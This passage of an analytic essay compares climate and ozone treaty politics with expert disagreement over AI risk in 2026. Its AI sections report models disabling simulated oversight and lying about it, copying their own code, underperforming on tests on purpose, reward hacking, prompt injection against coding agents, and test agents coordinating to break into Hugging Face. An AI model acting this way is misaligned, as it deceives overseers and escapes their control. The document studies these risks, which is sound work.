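The damage estimates that Orszag and Dinan reproduce from Sunstein allow a rough test of whether expected damage guided policy. Warming of 2.5°C would cost India 4.9 per cent of its output, Europe 2.8, the United States 0.45 and China 0.2, while Russia would gain 0.65 per cent. If expected damage guided policy, India should have pressed hardest for a treaty with targets for everyone, and Russia should have stayed out. Instead, India refused any target of its own and Russia ratified. Costs explain Russia's choice, since it had allowances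 to spare, and partly explain India's, since income per person there was about 820 dollars a year, against nearly 45,000 in the United States. The costs in Sunstein's comparison therefore explain a good deal of what countries did, but the benefits explain little outside Europe.

It is unclear whether anyone based their decisions on such calculations. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, denies that they did, even for ozone. He credits a coalition of officials and scientists in the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme, which pushed for strict controls against resistance from the White House. Sunstein's best evidence that they did is a remark by Benedick, the chief American negotiator, that a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers was "a major break" in the government's internal dispute. Grundmann and Sunstein may both be partly right.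 The study settled a dispute that peaked in 1987, but American negotiators had already asked for cuts of up to 95 per cent in December 1986. It therefore cannot have produced the American position, though it probably helped to preserve it.

Magraw says much the same of Kyoto from his own experience. He recalls that no analysis was generally accepted in the government, and he blames hostility to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and bitter partisanship. He also reports that when one of his staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign the Protocol, Bush answered that it "wouldn't be cool". This remark does not contradict Sunstein, who claims only that officials had a rough sense that the bargain was bad.

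Recent estimates of climate damage alter this calculation. In 2023 the EPA estimated that each tonne of CO2 does 190 dollars of damage worldwide. If a tenth of this fell on Americans, a government that counted only their losses would pay up to 19 dollars to avoid a tonne. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig put the damage above 1,000 dollars a tonne and concluded that a country as large as the United States would gain from cutting emissions even if no other country did. If they are right, climate resembles ozone, where Sunstein found that the United States would gain from acting alone. High estimates are fragile, however. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted another prominent one after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted it.

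The costs of cutting emissions have moved more reliably. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions found that measures costing less than 100 dollars a tonne could bring global emissions down to half their 2019 level by 2030, and that more than half of this reduction could come from measures costing less than 20 dollars a tonne. Even a fairly selfish government should therefore want cuts far deeper than Kyoto's. Most pledges have not been that ambitious, and American policy moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using the damage estimates wherever the law allowed, so the perceived costs and benefits in Sunstein's theory are partly a product of politics.

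Among the narrower measures, the HFC agreement fits his account well, since the remedy was cheap and avoided a substantial amount of warming. Shipping fits it less well. Switching to methanol, at 275 to 345 dollars a tonne, costs more than the damage it avoids on the EPA's estimate and far less on Bilal and Känzig's, so governments could reasonably disagree about whether to do it. But this comparison leaves out the American threats, so it can hardly explain why the majority for the framework had disappeared by October 2025.

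### Free riding

Nobody can force a government to join a treaty or to keep it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member does better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating, given how the others would react. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined such treaties in two models. In one, countries decide whether to join, and outsiders adjust their emissions. In the other, the same countries meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty improves little on what they would do without one.

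Because countries deal with each other repeatedly, treaty members can threaten to stop cutting if one of them cheats, but carrying out the threat hurts them too. In the ten-country example, nine members who abandon their cuts to punish a deserter each give up 5 units to make it lose 9. They would rather forgive and renegotiate, and the deserter knows this. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that full cooperation may be out of reach once three or more countries are involved. He adds that it is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the greatest gains, because a stronger temptation to cheat requires a harsher penalty, which members are less likely to impose.

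*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) uses a trade dispute to show that climate treaties lack effective enforcement. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The steel tariffs hurt identifiable trading partners, who had a reason to retaliate, and retaliation would have hurt only the offender. A tonne of CO2 harms everybody slightly, so no government has much reason to bear the expense of punishing whoever emitted it.

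The one Kyoto penalty that other countries could impose was to bar a country from selling or buying allowances, but this would also hurt some countries that had kept their promises. Barring a large seller would raise the price for every country that needed to buy, and barring a large buyer would cut the income of every seller.

Barrett argues that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, secure compliance and require deep cuts, all at once. Negotiators can usually satisfy one requirement by relaxing another. After the United States left Kyoto, Canada and Japan would not ratify without generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. The credit brought them in but weakened the cuts. Free riding can therefore persist in a treaty that everybody joins, because each member can promise too little. The Paris Agreement, with 194 parties and pledges close to existing policy, fits Barrett's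 1999 description of such agreements.

Barrett also has some evidence from before Kyoto. A 1988 conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its CO2 emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, without assigning the cut to anyone. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg adopted the target, and none of them met it. Barrett was less accurate about Kyoto's members. He thought several countries might miss their targets, including Spain, which was 38 percentage points off in 2005. All 36 full participants complied, some by buying credits. He had warned, however, that countries could comply by buying surplus allowances without lowering emissions, which is roughly what happened.

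Barrett also proposed splitting climate into separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with suitable enforcement, and he named HFCs as a candidate for a treaty modelled on Montreal. Kyoto instead covered several gases together, which proved expensive. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, and some could make almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant they were built to produce. Michael Wara, an American legal scholar, calculated that paying for the destruction directly would have cost less than 100 million euros and saved 4.6 billion. Eight years after Barrett's article, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Because his proposal came first, this is stronger support for his theory than its fit with events already known, although a cheap remedy helped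 there too.

The theory explains the ozone treaty's trade limits. A government will bar trade with outsiders only if the ban does not hurt it more than it hurts them. The ozone ban also protected members, because production they gave up would otherwise have moved abroad. The theory explains the Multilateral Fund equally well. Barrett argued that payments to poorer countries turn the enforcement problem into one of making rich countries pay. The latest funding round supports his argument, since it was well below the treaty's own estimate of need.

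The free-rider theory does worst on shipping. Ports could have enforced the rules on every ship, but the framework stalled before governments adopted any. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed having such a treaty, so they were not free riders.

### Winners and losers inside countries

In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that other rich countries adopted one too. They refused, and the Community dropped it. Barrett describes this as a failure of collective action between countries. But the tax might well have failed whatever the United States and Japan did, because Britain objected to any European power to tax and energy-intensive industries lobbied hard against the plan.

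Many climate episodes could be explained by either free riding or domestic conflict, and *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2020) argues that scholars have too readily chosen free riding. If free riding were the main obstacle, Aklin and Mildenberger reason, governments should act when others act and hold back when no treaty restrains free riders. After reviewing statistics, archives and interviews, they report little sign of either pattern. They argue that governments adopt or abandon climate policies for domestic reasons, depending on whether those who would pay or those who would gain have more power.

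*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a blog post on a later paper by Sunstein, shows why a country's overall costs and benefits may have little influence on its climate policy. A carbon tax that replaces existing business taxes can fail even if it would leave the economy no worse off. The few industries that would pay more know who they are and will organise against it, while the many people who would each gain a little will not organise to support it.

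Europe's behaviour after 2001 supports Aklin and Mildenberger. The European Union ratified Kyoto without the United States and began emissions trading among its own firms in 2005, when most of its competitors faced no limit. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of free riding do not imply the patterns that Aklin and Mildenberger stress are missing. In the expensive version of the ten-country example, a country does better by staying out whatever the others do, so a free rider does not respond to them. Barrett had noted that where each extra tonne does more harm than the last, a country even gains by cutting less when others cut more. Countries may also make whatever cuts pay for themselves, with or without a treaty. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that governments are waiting for each other, but it does not rule out that they are tempted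 to free ride.

Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), ask who wins, who loses and how this changes. They define assets broadly, to include capital, labour and natural resources. Some assets, such as coal plants and oilfields, cause warming, and climate policy destroys their value. Others, such as coastal property, lose their value to climate change itself. Both groups of owners are therefore fighting for survival, and Colgan (2020) summarises the choice as one between Miami Beach and ExxonMobil. The conflict should intensify as the losses get closer.

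Green (2025), in *Existential Politics*, explains that oil companies have mostly won so far because they stand to lose trillions of dollars, while the owners of clean industries are fewer and politically weaker. She argues that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero targets suit fossil fuel owners, and would rather use tax, finance and trade rules to create new owners of clean assets and constrain the old ones. *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, a reply to the 2021 article in E-International Relations, calls the argument inspiring but limited. One limit is that if assets include labour and natural resources, almost any policy can be described afterwards as the victory of one set of owners over another.

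American policy since 2022 is a harder test of the theory. Congress passed large clean energy subsidies that year, and much of the resulting investment went to Republican-held districts. In August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the tax credits hastily. In July 2025 those still in the House voted for the law that ended the wind and solar credits early. The investment had created new owners of clean energy assets, as the theory requires, but party loyalty was stronger, at least for the moment.

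The domestic account explains the narrower measures better than the other explanations do. The leading makers of CFCs, and later Honeywell and Chemours, could expect to sell the replacements, but no comparable American company stood to gain from the shipping rules. Britain's position on CFCs followed ICI's more closely than it followed the risk of skin damage in Britain.

The account does not fully explain votes that depart from local interests. Senators from Massachusetts as well as West Virginia supported the Senate's unanimous resolution of 1997. Domestic contests in India and Panama also cannot easily explain why both countries changed sides on shipping within six months, when the pressure came from abroad.

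Trade policy may eventually help show whether domestic politics or free riding better explains the weak commitments. Colgan and his co-authors expect countries with stronger climate policies to break with existing trade arrangements, and since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. Barrett had warned that such charges would be hard to calculate, and that blunter trade penalties might provoke retaliation. Russia complained to the WTO about the EU charge in 2025. Türkiye, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law the same year to set up its own carbon market. So far the evidence is consistent with both explanations, since the charge penalises outsiders and gives their exporters a reason to want a carbon price at home.

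### Agreement on the danger

All the explanations above assume that governments believed the science. Delegates approved the IPCC's summaries, but the legislators and voters who had to accept the costs had not taken part, and some people worked to keep them unconvinced.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few American physicists who had made their names in weapons and space research went on to dispute the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate. One of them, Frederick Seitz, was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences who had directed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. In June 1996 he accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" than any he had seen. He was referring to changes that Ben Santer had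 made to his chapter after the Madrid plenary, at the panel's request. Oreskes and Conway find that these men cared less about money than about stopping government regulation, which they associated with socialism. Making the science look unsettled was enough for that purpose, even if they did not win the scientific argument.

Companies had more ordinary motives. In 1998, soon after the Kyoto conference, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to persuade the public and the press that climate science was uncertain. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes, compared the company's forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with later measurements and found 63 to 83 per cent of them accurate.

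If organised doubt were decisive, however, it should have worked on ozone, where the science was younger. In the 1970s DuPont took part in a publicity campaign against the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". American consumers still halved their purchases of aerosol sprays. Sunstein attributes this to skin cancer being easy to picture and spray cans being easy to give up. Few people could give up petrol as easily. DuPont stopped resisting once it expected to sell replacements. Doubt seems to last as long as its sponsors have nothing else to sell. If so, it is partly a tool in the domestic conflict and not a separate cause.

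Partisan division also explains only part of the weakness. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, in *A Widening Gap* (2008), traced Gallup's polls of American voters. In the late 1990s slightly under half of both Republicans and Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats and about two fifths of Republicans said so. This gap helps explain why American policy now reverses with each change of president. It cannot explain why the Senate rejected Kyoto's terms in 1997, when the two parties' voters hardly differed.

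Governments that do accept the science have never agreed on how much risk to run. In 1996 the European Union's governments chose 2°C as the limit, arguing that damage to food, water and ecosystems would increase significantly beyond it. Barrett asked what probability of staying below 2°C the world should aim for, and whether other countries would accept the limit once they knew how much it would cost or how much nuclear power it might require.

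The choice of probability alone makes a large difference to the carbon budget. In 2021 the IPCC calculated that from 2020 the world could emit 1,350 billion tonnes of CO2 for an even chance of staying below 2°C, but only 900 billion for an 83 per cent chance. The gap, 450 billion tonnes, is more than ten years of global emissions. Two governments can therefore accept the whole report, adopt the same limit and still differ by a decade on how fast to act. Magraw thinks this is where climate differs most from ozone, because uncertainty about local effects, feedbacks and tipping points is so much greater for climate.

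Agreeing on the danger does not commit a government to cutting emissions. The blog post on Sunstein's paper describes a hypothetical case in which an international court lets Bangladesh choose between compensation and an order that the United States cut its emissions. Bangladesh might well take the money and spend it on flood defences, which would protect it sooner than emissions cuts would.

Doubt about the danger explains the narrower measures least well. The Montreal negotiators settled on a 50 per cent cut in CFCs without agreeing how much ozone loss was acceptable. The American law on HFCs was signed by a president who rejects the climate hazard. In the shipping dispute, the United States attacked the charge as a tax, while Russia and the Gulf states said they accepted the aim. Doubt clearly mattered in Britain, whose government cited uncertain science against CFC controls until about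 1988. But according to Grundmann, other European governments had outmanoeuvred it by then, so it had to accept the treaty before it accepted the evidence.

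## AI: what experts agree is dangerous

Doubts about the danger explain little of what governments did about ozone, HFCs and shipping, but they may explain more of the response to AI, because experts still disagree about its worst harms. How much they disagree depends on the hazard. Child-protection groups already find AI-generated abuse images, and criminals already use AI to hack. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them, is still mainly a forecast.

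### Three documents with one author in common

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), released in February, reviews research published before December 2025 and was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Governments asked for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. In July the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on a wider range of subjects, including children's rights and the languages that AI systems handle badly. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and excluded military AI from its mandate. According to NDTV, the panel's 40 members serve independently of governments and companies.

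In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) took up a narrower question in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies today's systems, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. Senior people at competing companies were thus willing to discuss the possibility under their own names, though this does not tell us how likely any of them thinks it is.

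Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the September paper with 21 others. The UN panel also cites the safety report for several of its main points. Agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

None of these documents has the standing of an IPCC summary, which governments approve line by line. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on the safety report, but its writers had full discretion over the content. The list of nominating countries includes China, India and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. The UN panel describes its text as a "broad consensus" among its members, none of whom has to endorse every point. A government can therefore ignore either document without contradicting anything its delegates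 approved.

### Harms that people already suffer

The best-established harms have already happened. The UN panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexualised fakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. Families have sued companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and courts have not yet decided many of the claims.

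Experts agree that such harms occur but are much less certain of their scale. Bengio and colleagues call the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate fakes well documented, but say systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited. Evidence on jobs is even thinner. Research cited by the UN panel found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel lists employment among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

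International agreement is easier on these harms than on CO2. When a country punishes the makers of fake images, its own citizens get much of the benefit, even if some of the offenders live abroad.

### Hacking

Experts agree that AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in software. CyberGym tests whether an AI system can reproduce known flaws in 1,507 real programming tasks. According to the UN panel, the best score rose from 22.6 per cent in 2025 to 83.1 per cent in 2026. One system found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

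In February Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in their operations. In one intrusion, according to the developer whose system the attackers used, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and humans stepped in only at critical points. Bengio and colleagues had found no report of a real attack that an AI system carried out from start to finish. Systems still lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors.

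Both assessments leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The same ability helps both, and the evidence is mixed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, after it began using advanced models to look for them. But attackers who hid instructions in documents and code tricked widely used AI coding agents in up to 84 per cent of attempts. An AI agent acts towards a goal with little supervision, for instance by running programs or browsing the web, so an attacker who deceives one can make it run harmful commands.

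A rise in attacks would not be conclusive either. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could reflect better detection, and that investigators can rarely tell how much AI contributed to an attack.

### Biological weapons

The assessments agree that AI systems hold dangerous biological knowledge, but nobody knows what will follow from it. In one study, a model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at solving problems in virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

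A written test leaves out most of what a weapon-maker needs, such as materials, equipment and practical skill. Uplift studies come closer to measuring the danger by comparing novices who have an AI system with similar novices who have only ordinary sources such as the internet. These studies are difficult to run, and substantial uncertainty remains about how test scores translate into risk. The UN panel says AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered agents, but it lists the extent of the danger among its evidence gaps and calls it "poorly understood".

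The companies acted because they could not rule out a harm, so their decision does not prove danger. This is a lower standard than showing that the harm is likely. DuPont's 1975 promise on CFCs, by contrast, required evidence of harm first.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They think this would require capable systems that tend to use their abilities against human control, in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

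Researchers have seen early signs of dangerous abilities in AI models. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server. Some models recognise when they are being tested and score lower on tests of dangerous abilities if they are told that a high score will lead to restrictions on their use. Models also exploit loopholes in tests, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after a system's release.

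The February text nonetheless states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They reliably failed at long tasks and could not pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The text describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the danger as unusually ambiguous. It reports that some experts consider the danger implausible, while others find even human extinction plausible.

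The UN panel used firmer language five months later. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and it reports growing evidence that AI agents already violate their instructions. It expects the risk of losing control of agents to grow significantly as people give them more freedom. The two documents contradict each other less than this suggests, because the panel does not limit "loss of control" to cases in which control is almost impossible to regain. Its concern includes an agent that ignores an instruction and is then switched off, which the February definition excludes.

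The panel's firmest statements are also about what science cannot rule out. Bengio said at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, but it is compatible with almost any probability of catastrophic harm.

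How soon dangerous abilities might arrive depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research. According to the UN panel, AI agents beat human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fall on eight-hour tasks. The panel says these results are already out of date and should be treated as a minimum. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

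### What surveys of experts show

Surveys give a rough measure of how much experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and a smaller study in 2023.

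| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 per cent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI | 10 per cent |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3 per cent |
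| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| 11 people worried about AI, 2023 | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20 per cent |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12 per cent |

The first two rows cannot both be right as estimates of one group's beliefs, because disaster through loss of control is only one kind of AI disaster and so cannot be likelier than AI disaster overall. Grace and her colleagues put the two questions to different, randomly chosen respondents, and the extra detail about loss of control apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. The averages, 16 and 19 per cent, are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

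The survey by Grace and her colleagues may also overstate researchers' concern, because only about 15 per cent of those contacted took part, and people who worry about the subject may be more likely to reply. The two groups in the 2023 study spent weeks discussing their reasons and hardly changed their estimates. Yet much of their disagreement was about timing. When the organisers asked about very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, defined more broadly than extinction, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30.

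Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew the least about the arguments were also the least worried. This could mean that the arguments are persuasive, or that people already inclined to worry read more about them.

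All of these answers predate the agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. They do show that opinions varied widely before the newest evidence.

### The case against alarm

The most developed objection comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything because factories and institutions had to reorganise around it. They accept that AI abilities may advance quickly, but argue that the risk of catastrophe depends on how much power a system has, and that a system acquires power only when people give it some. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies have strong reasons to try a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. A system that pursued its goals by seizing resources or deceiving its operators would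 usually fail those trials long before it ran anything critical.

They reason in a similar way about misuse. A model asked to write a convincing email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put most defences at the point of attack, such as in email filters and faster software repairs. They also doubt that the survey figures mean much. In a 2024 essay they argued that forecasters of extinction have no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their estimates are only intuitions expressed as numbers.

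Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on the assessments, Narayanan as a senior adviser to Bengio and colleagues and Kapoor as a member of the writing group. This probably helps explain why the February text devotes so much space to disagreement.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, mainly disputes the forecast of how capable AI will become. In 2023 he called AI "an amplifier of human intelligence", and he regards discussions of existential risk as ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. He told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan properly. He expects truly powerful systems to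 have a different design, which engineers will learn to make safe as they build it, much as they did with jet engines.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares much of LeCun's diagnosis but disagrees with him about policy. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model was general intelligence, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause, and he has argued for strict regulation, because an unreliable system can do great harm once people trust it.

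LeCun's argument does not rule out danger from AI that falls short of human-level intelligence. A system might break into computers and deceive its testers without understanding the physical world as people do, and the models he considers a dead end have improved at both. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better because it can hold even if AI becomes powerful. But it assumes that companies test systems inside barriers that work, and some of those barriers failed in the summer of 2026.

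### The 2026 break-ins

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, investigated. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

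The agents had some of the abilities needed for loss of control, and faulty isolation gave them the opportunity. Their tendency to leave the permitted area seems to have come from pursuing a high score, the kind of reward hacking researchers had already seen in laboratories. They did not prevent OpenAI from regaining control. But the company did not trace the attack of 11 to 13 July to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. This delay weakens the case for relying on operators to notice trouble early.

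It is harder to show that the incidents changed anyone's stated opinion. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he "felt very viscerally" about one breach, but that describes a feeling and not a revised estimate. The clearest change is in the views of Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually and people to make it safe. According to Semafor, he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He said this as he joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, and Semafor does not attribute the statement to the break-ins.

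Hinton's view seems not to have changed. He told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor also reports, and in December 2024 he had put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki described growing dangers in September and hoped that the industry would slow down. Roughly 1,300 AI company employees signed a statement asking for government help in pacing AI development. Jack Clark introduced it in his newsletter with "After the warning shots come the pleas", so he, at least, saw a connection between the warning shots and the statement.

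LeCun and Marcus made their September remarks after the break-ins, and neither had changed his view of what the technology can do. The incidents seem to have made people who were already worried speak more urgently, but not to have persuaded the best-known sceptics.

### Climate in 1990 and AI in 2026

It is fairer to compare the AI assessments with the IPCC's 1990 report than with its 2021 report, which followed three more decades of research. In 1990 the panel's scientists had not yet detected human-caused warming, but they projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, if emissions kept growing. Governments adopted the climate convention less than two years later.

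But climate scientists in 1990 had two advantages. They had measured the rising concentration of CO2 directly since 1958, and they agreed on the physics of how it warms the planet. AI researchers have similar measurements of capability. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. But they lack an accepted account of how capability leads to damage, comparable to the greenhouse effect. Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to say whether or how today's abilities would grow into a risk of losing control.

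| Hazard | Established | Open | Closest point in climate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images, fraud, harm from chatbots | People suffer these harms now | How many, and how badly | After 1995: effect detected, size uncertain |
| Hacking | AI finds flaws, and attackers use it | Whether attackers or defenders gain more | About 1995 |
| Biological weapons | Models match experts on written tests | Whether a novice could make a weapon | 1990: danger plausible, effect not yet observed |
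| Loss of control | Models deceive and evade oversight in tests | Whether future systems could and would escape control | Before 1990: experts dispute the mechanism |

Estimates of the danger from AI are also further apart. The top of the IPCC's 1990 range was two and a half times the bottom. The tournament's AI experts gave a chance of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and the medians of the two groups in the 2023 study differed by a factor of more than 160. The comparison is rough, since the IPCC range is for the size of an effect and the AI estimates are for the chance of an event. Agreement can come quickly when the mechanism is clear. According to the New York Times essay, physicists concluded within months of discovering nuclear fission that it could be used to build a bomb.

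Governments have already acknowledged part of the danger from AI in writing. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. This wording is about as specific as the 1992 climate convention's "dangerous" interference with the climate, but the declaration is not a treaty. Governments adopted a framework convention on ozone before anyone had published the discovery of the ozone hole. Uncertainty as great as that about the climate in 1990 therefore does not prevent a general treaty on AI, but the climate record gives no reason to expect such a treaty to bring firm commitments.

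The July report is more cautious than UN officials' statements about it, especially in its list of evidence gaps. Officials have presented the report as if the question were settled. The secretary-general, António Guterres, said "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026). His technology envoy called the findings "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", the United Nations announced. But governments can easily set the findings aside, because none of them approved the text.

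Its central warning is that policymakers need evidence to decide, but by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late" to act on it. Bengio and his co-authors describe the same dilemma and also stress the opposite risk, that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

Climate scientists had time to repeat their assessment five times while the hazard grew fairly slowly. The length of tasks that AI can complete more than triples in a year if it doubles every seven months, and grows eightfold if it doubles every four. An annual report on AI can therefore be badly out of date before the next one appears. The next report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the official page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

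The warning is strongest for loss of control. The ozone hole gave governments proof of damage while they could still repair it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe because it would not recover. If so, the only conclusive evidence of the danger would be the catastrophe itself. Smaller accidents such as the break-ins offer some warning, but experts disagree about whether they are early versions of the same problem or ordinary security failures.

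### Why the disagreement may matter most

The best argument that disagreement about the danger is the main obstacle to an AI treaty is based on who would suffer. With CO2, a country can free ride on other countries' cuts, so believing the science more strongly changes its choice very little. But if a company lost control of an AI system, its own country would be among the victims. A government that thought this likely would have a selfish reason to hold back.

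Suppose that building a powerful system is worth 4 units to a country, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100. A government that accepts the researchers' median of 5 per cent expects to lose 5 units to catastrophe if it builds, so it does better to wait. One that accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent expects to lose less than half a unit, so it builds. A change of belief within the range of current expert opinion is enough to reverse the decision here, but it was not in the expensive version of the ten-country example.

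Building the system still does more expected harm than good if another country builds a similar one with its own separate 5 per cent risk. A second system raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 9.75 per cent, which adds an expected loss of 4.75 units, more than the 4 gained. The result can change if falling behind the rival is itself harmful, because building is then worth more than 4.

Disagreement about the hazard also makes it harder to identify a remedy. Everyone who accepted the climate science wanted less CO2 in the air, and argued about how much less and at whose expense. People who fear different things from AI want conflicting measures. If the main danger is misuse by outsiders, wide access to strong systems helps defenders repair their software, as Mozilla did. But if the main danger is the systems themselves, wide access makes an accident more likely. Governments can hardly negotiate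 over who should do more until they agree on which danger they are trying to prevent.

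## AI: who would have to act, and at what cost

In May 2023, soon after he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that giving advice on climate change is easy because "you just stop burning carbon", but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". If he was right, scientists could tell governments what would work for climate but cannot do the same for AI. Governments would then be arguing about who should carry out and pay for a remedy that nobody has identified.

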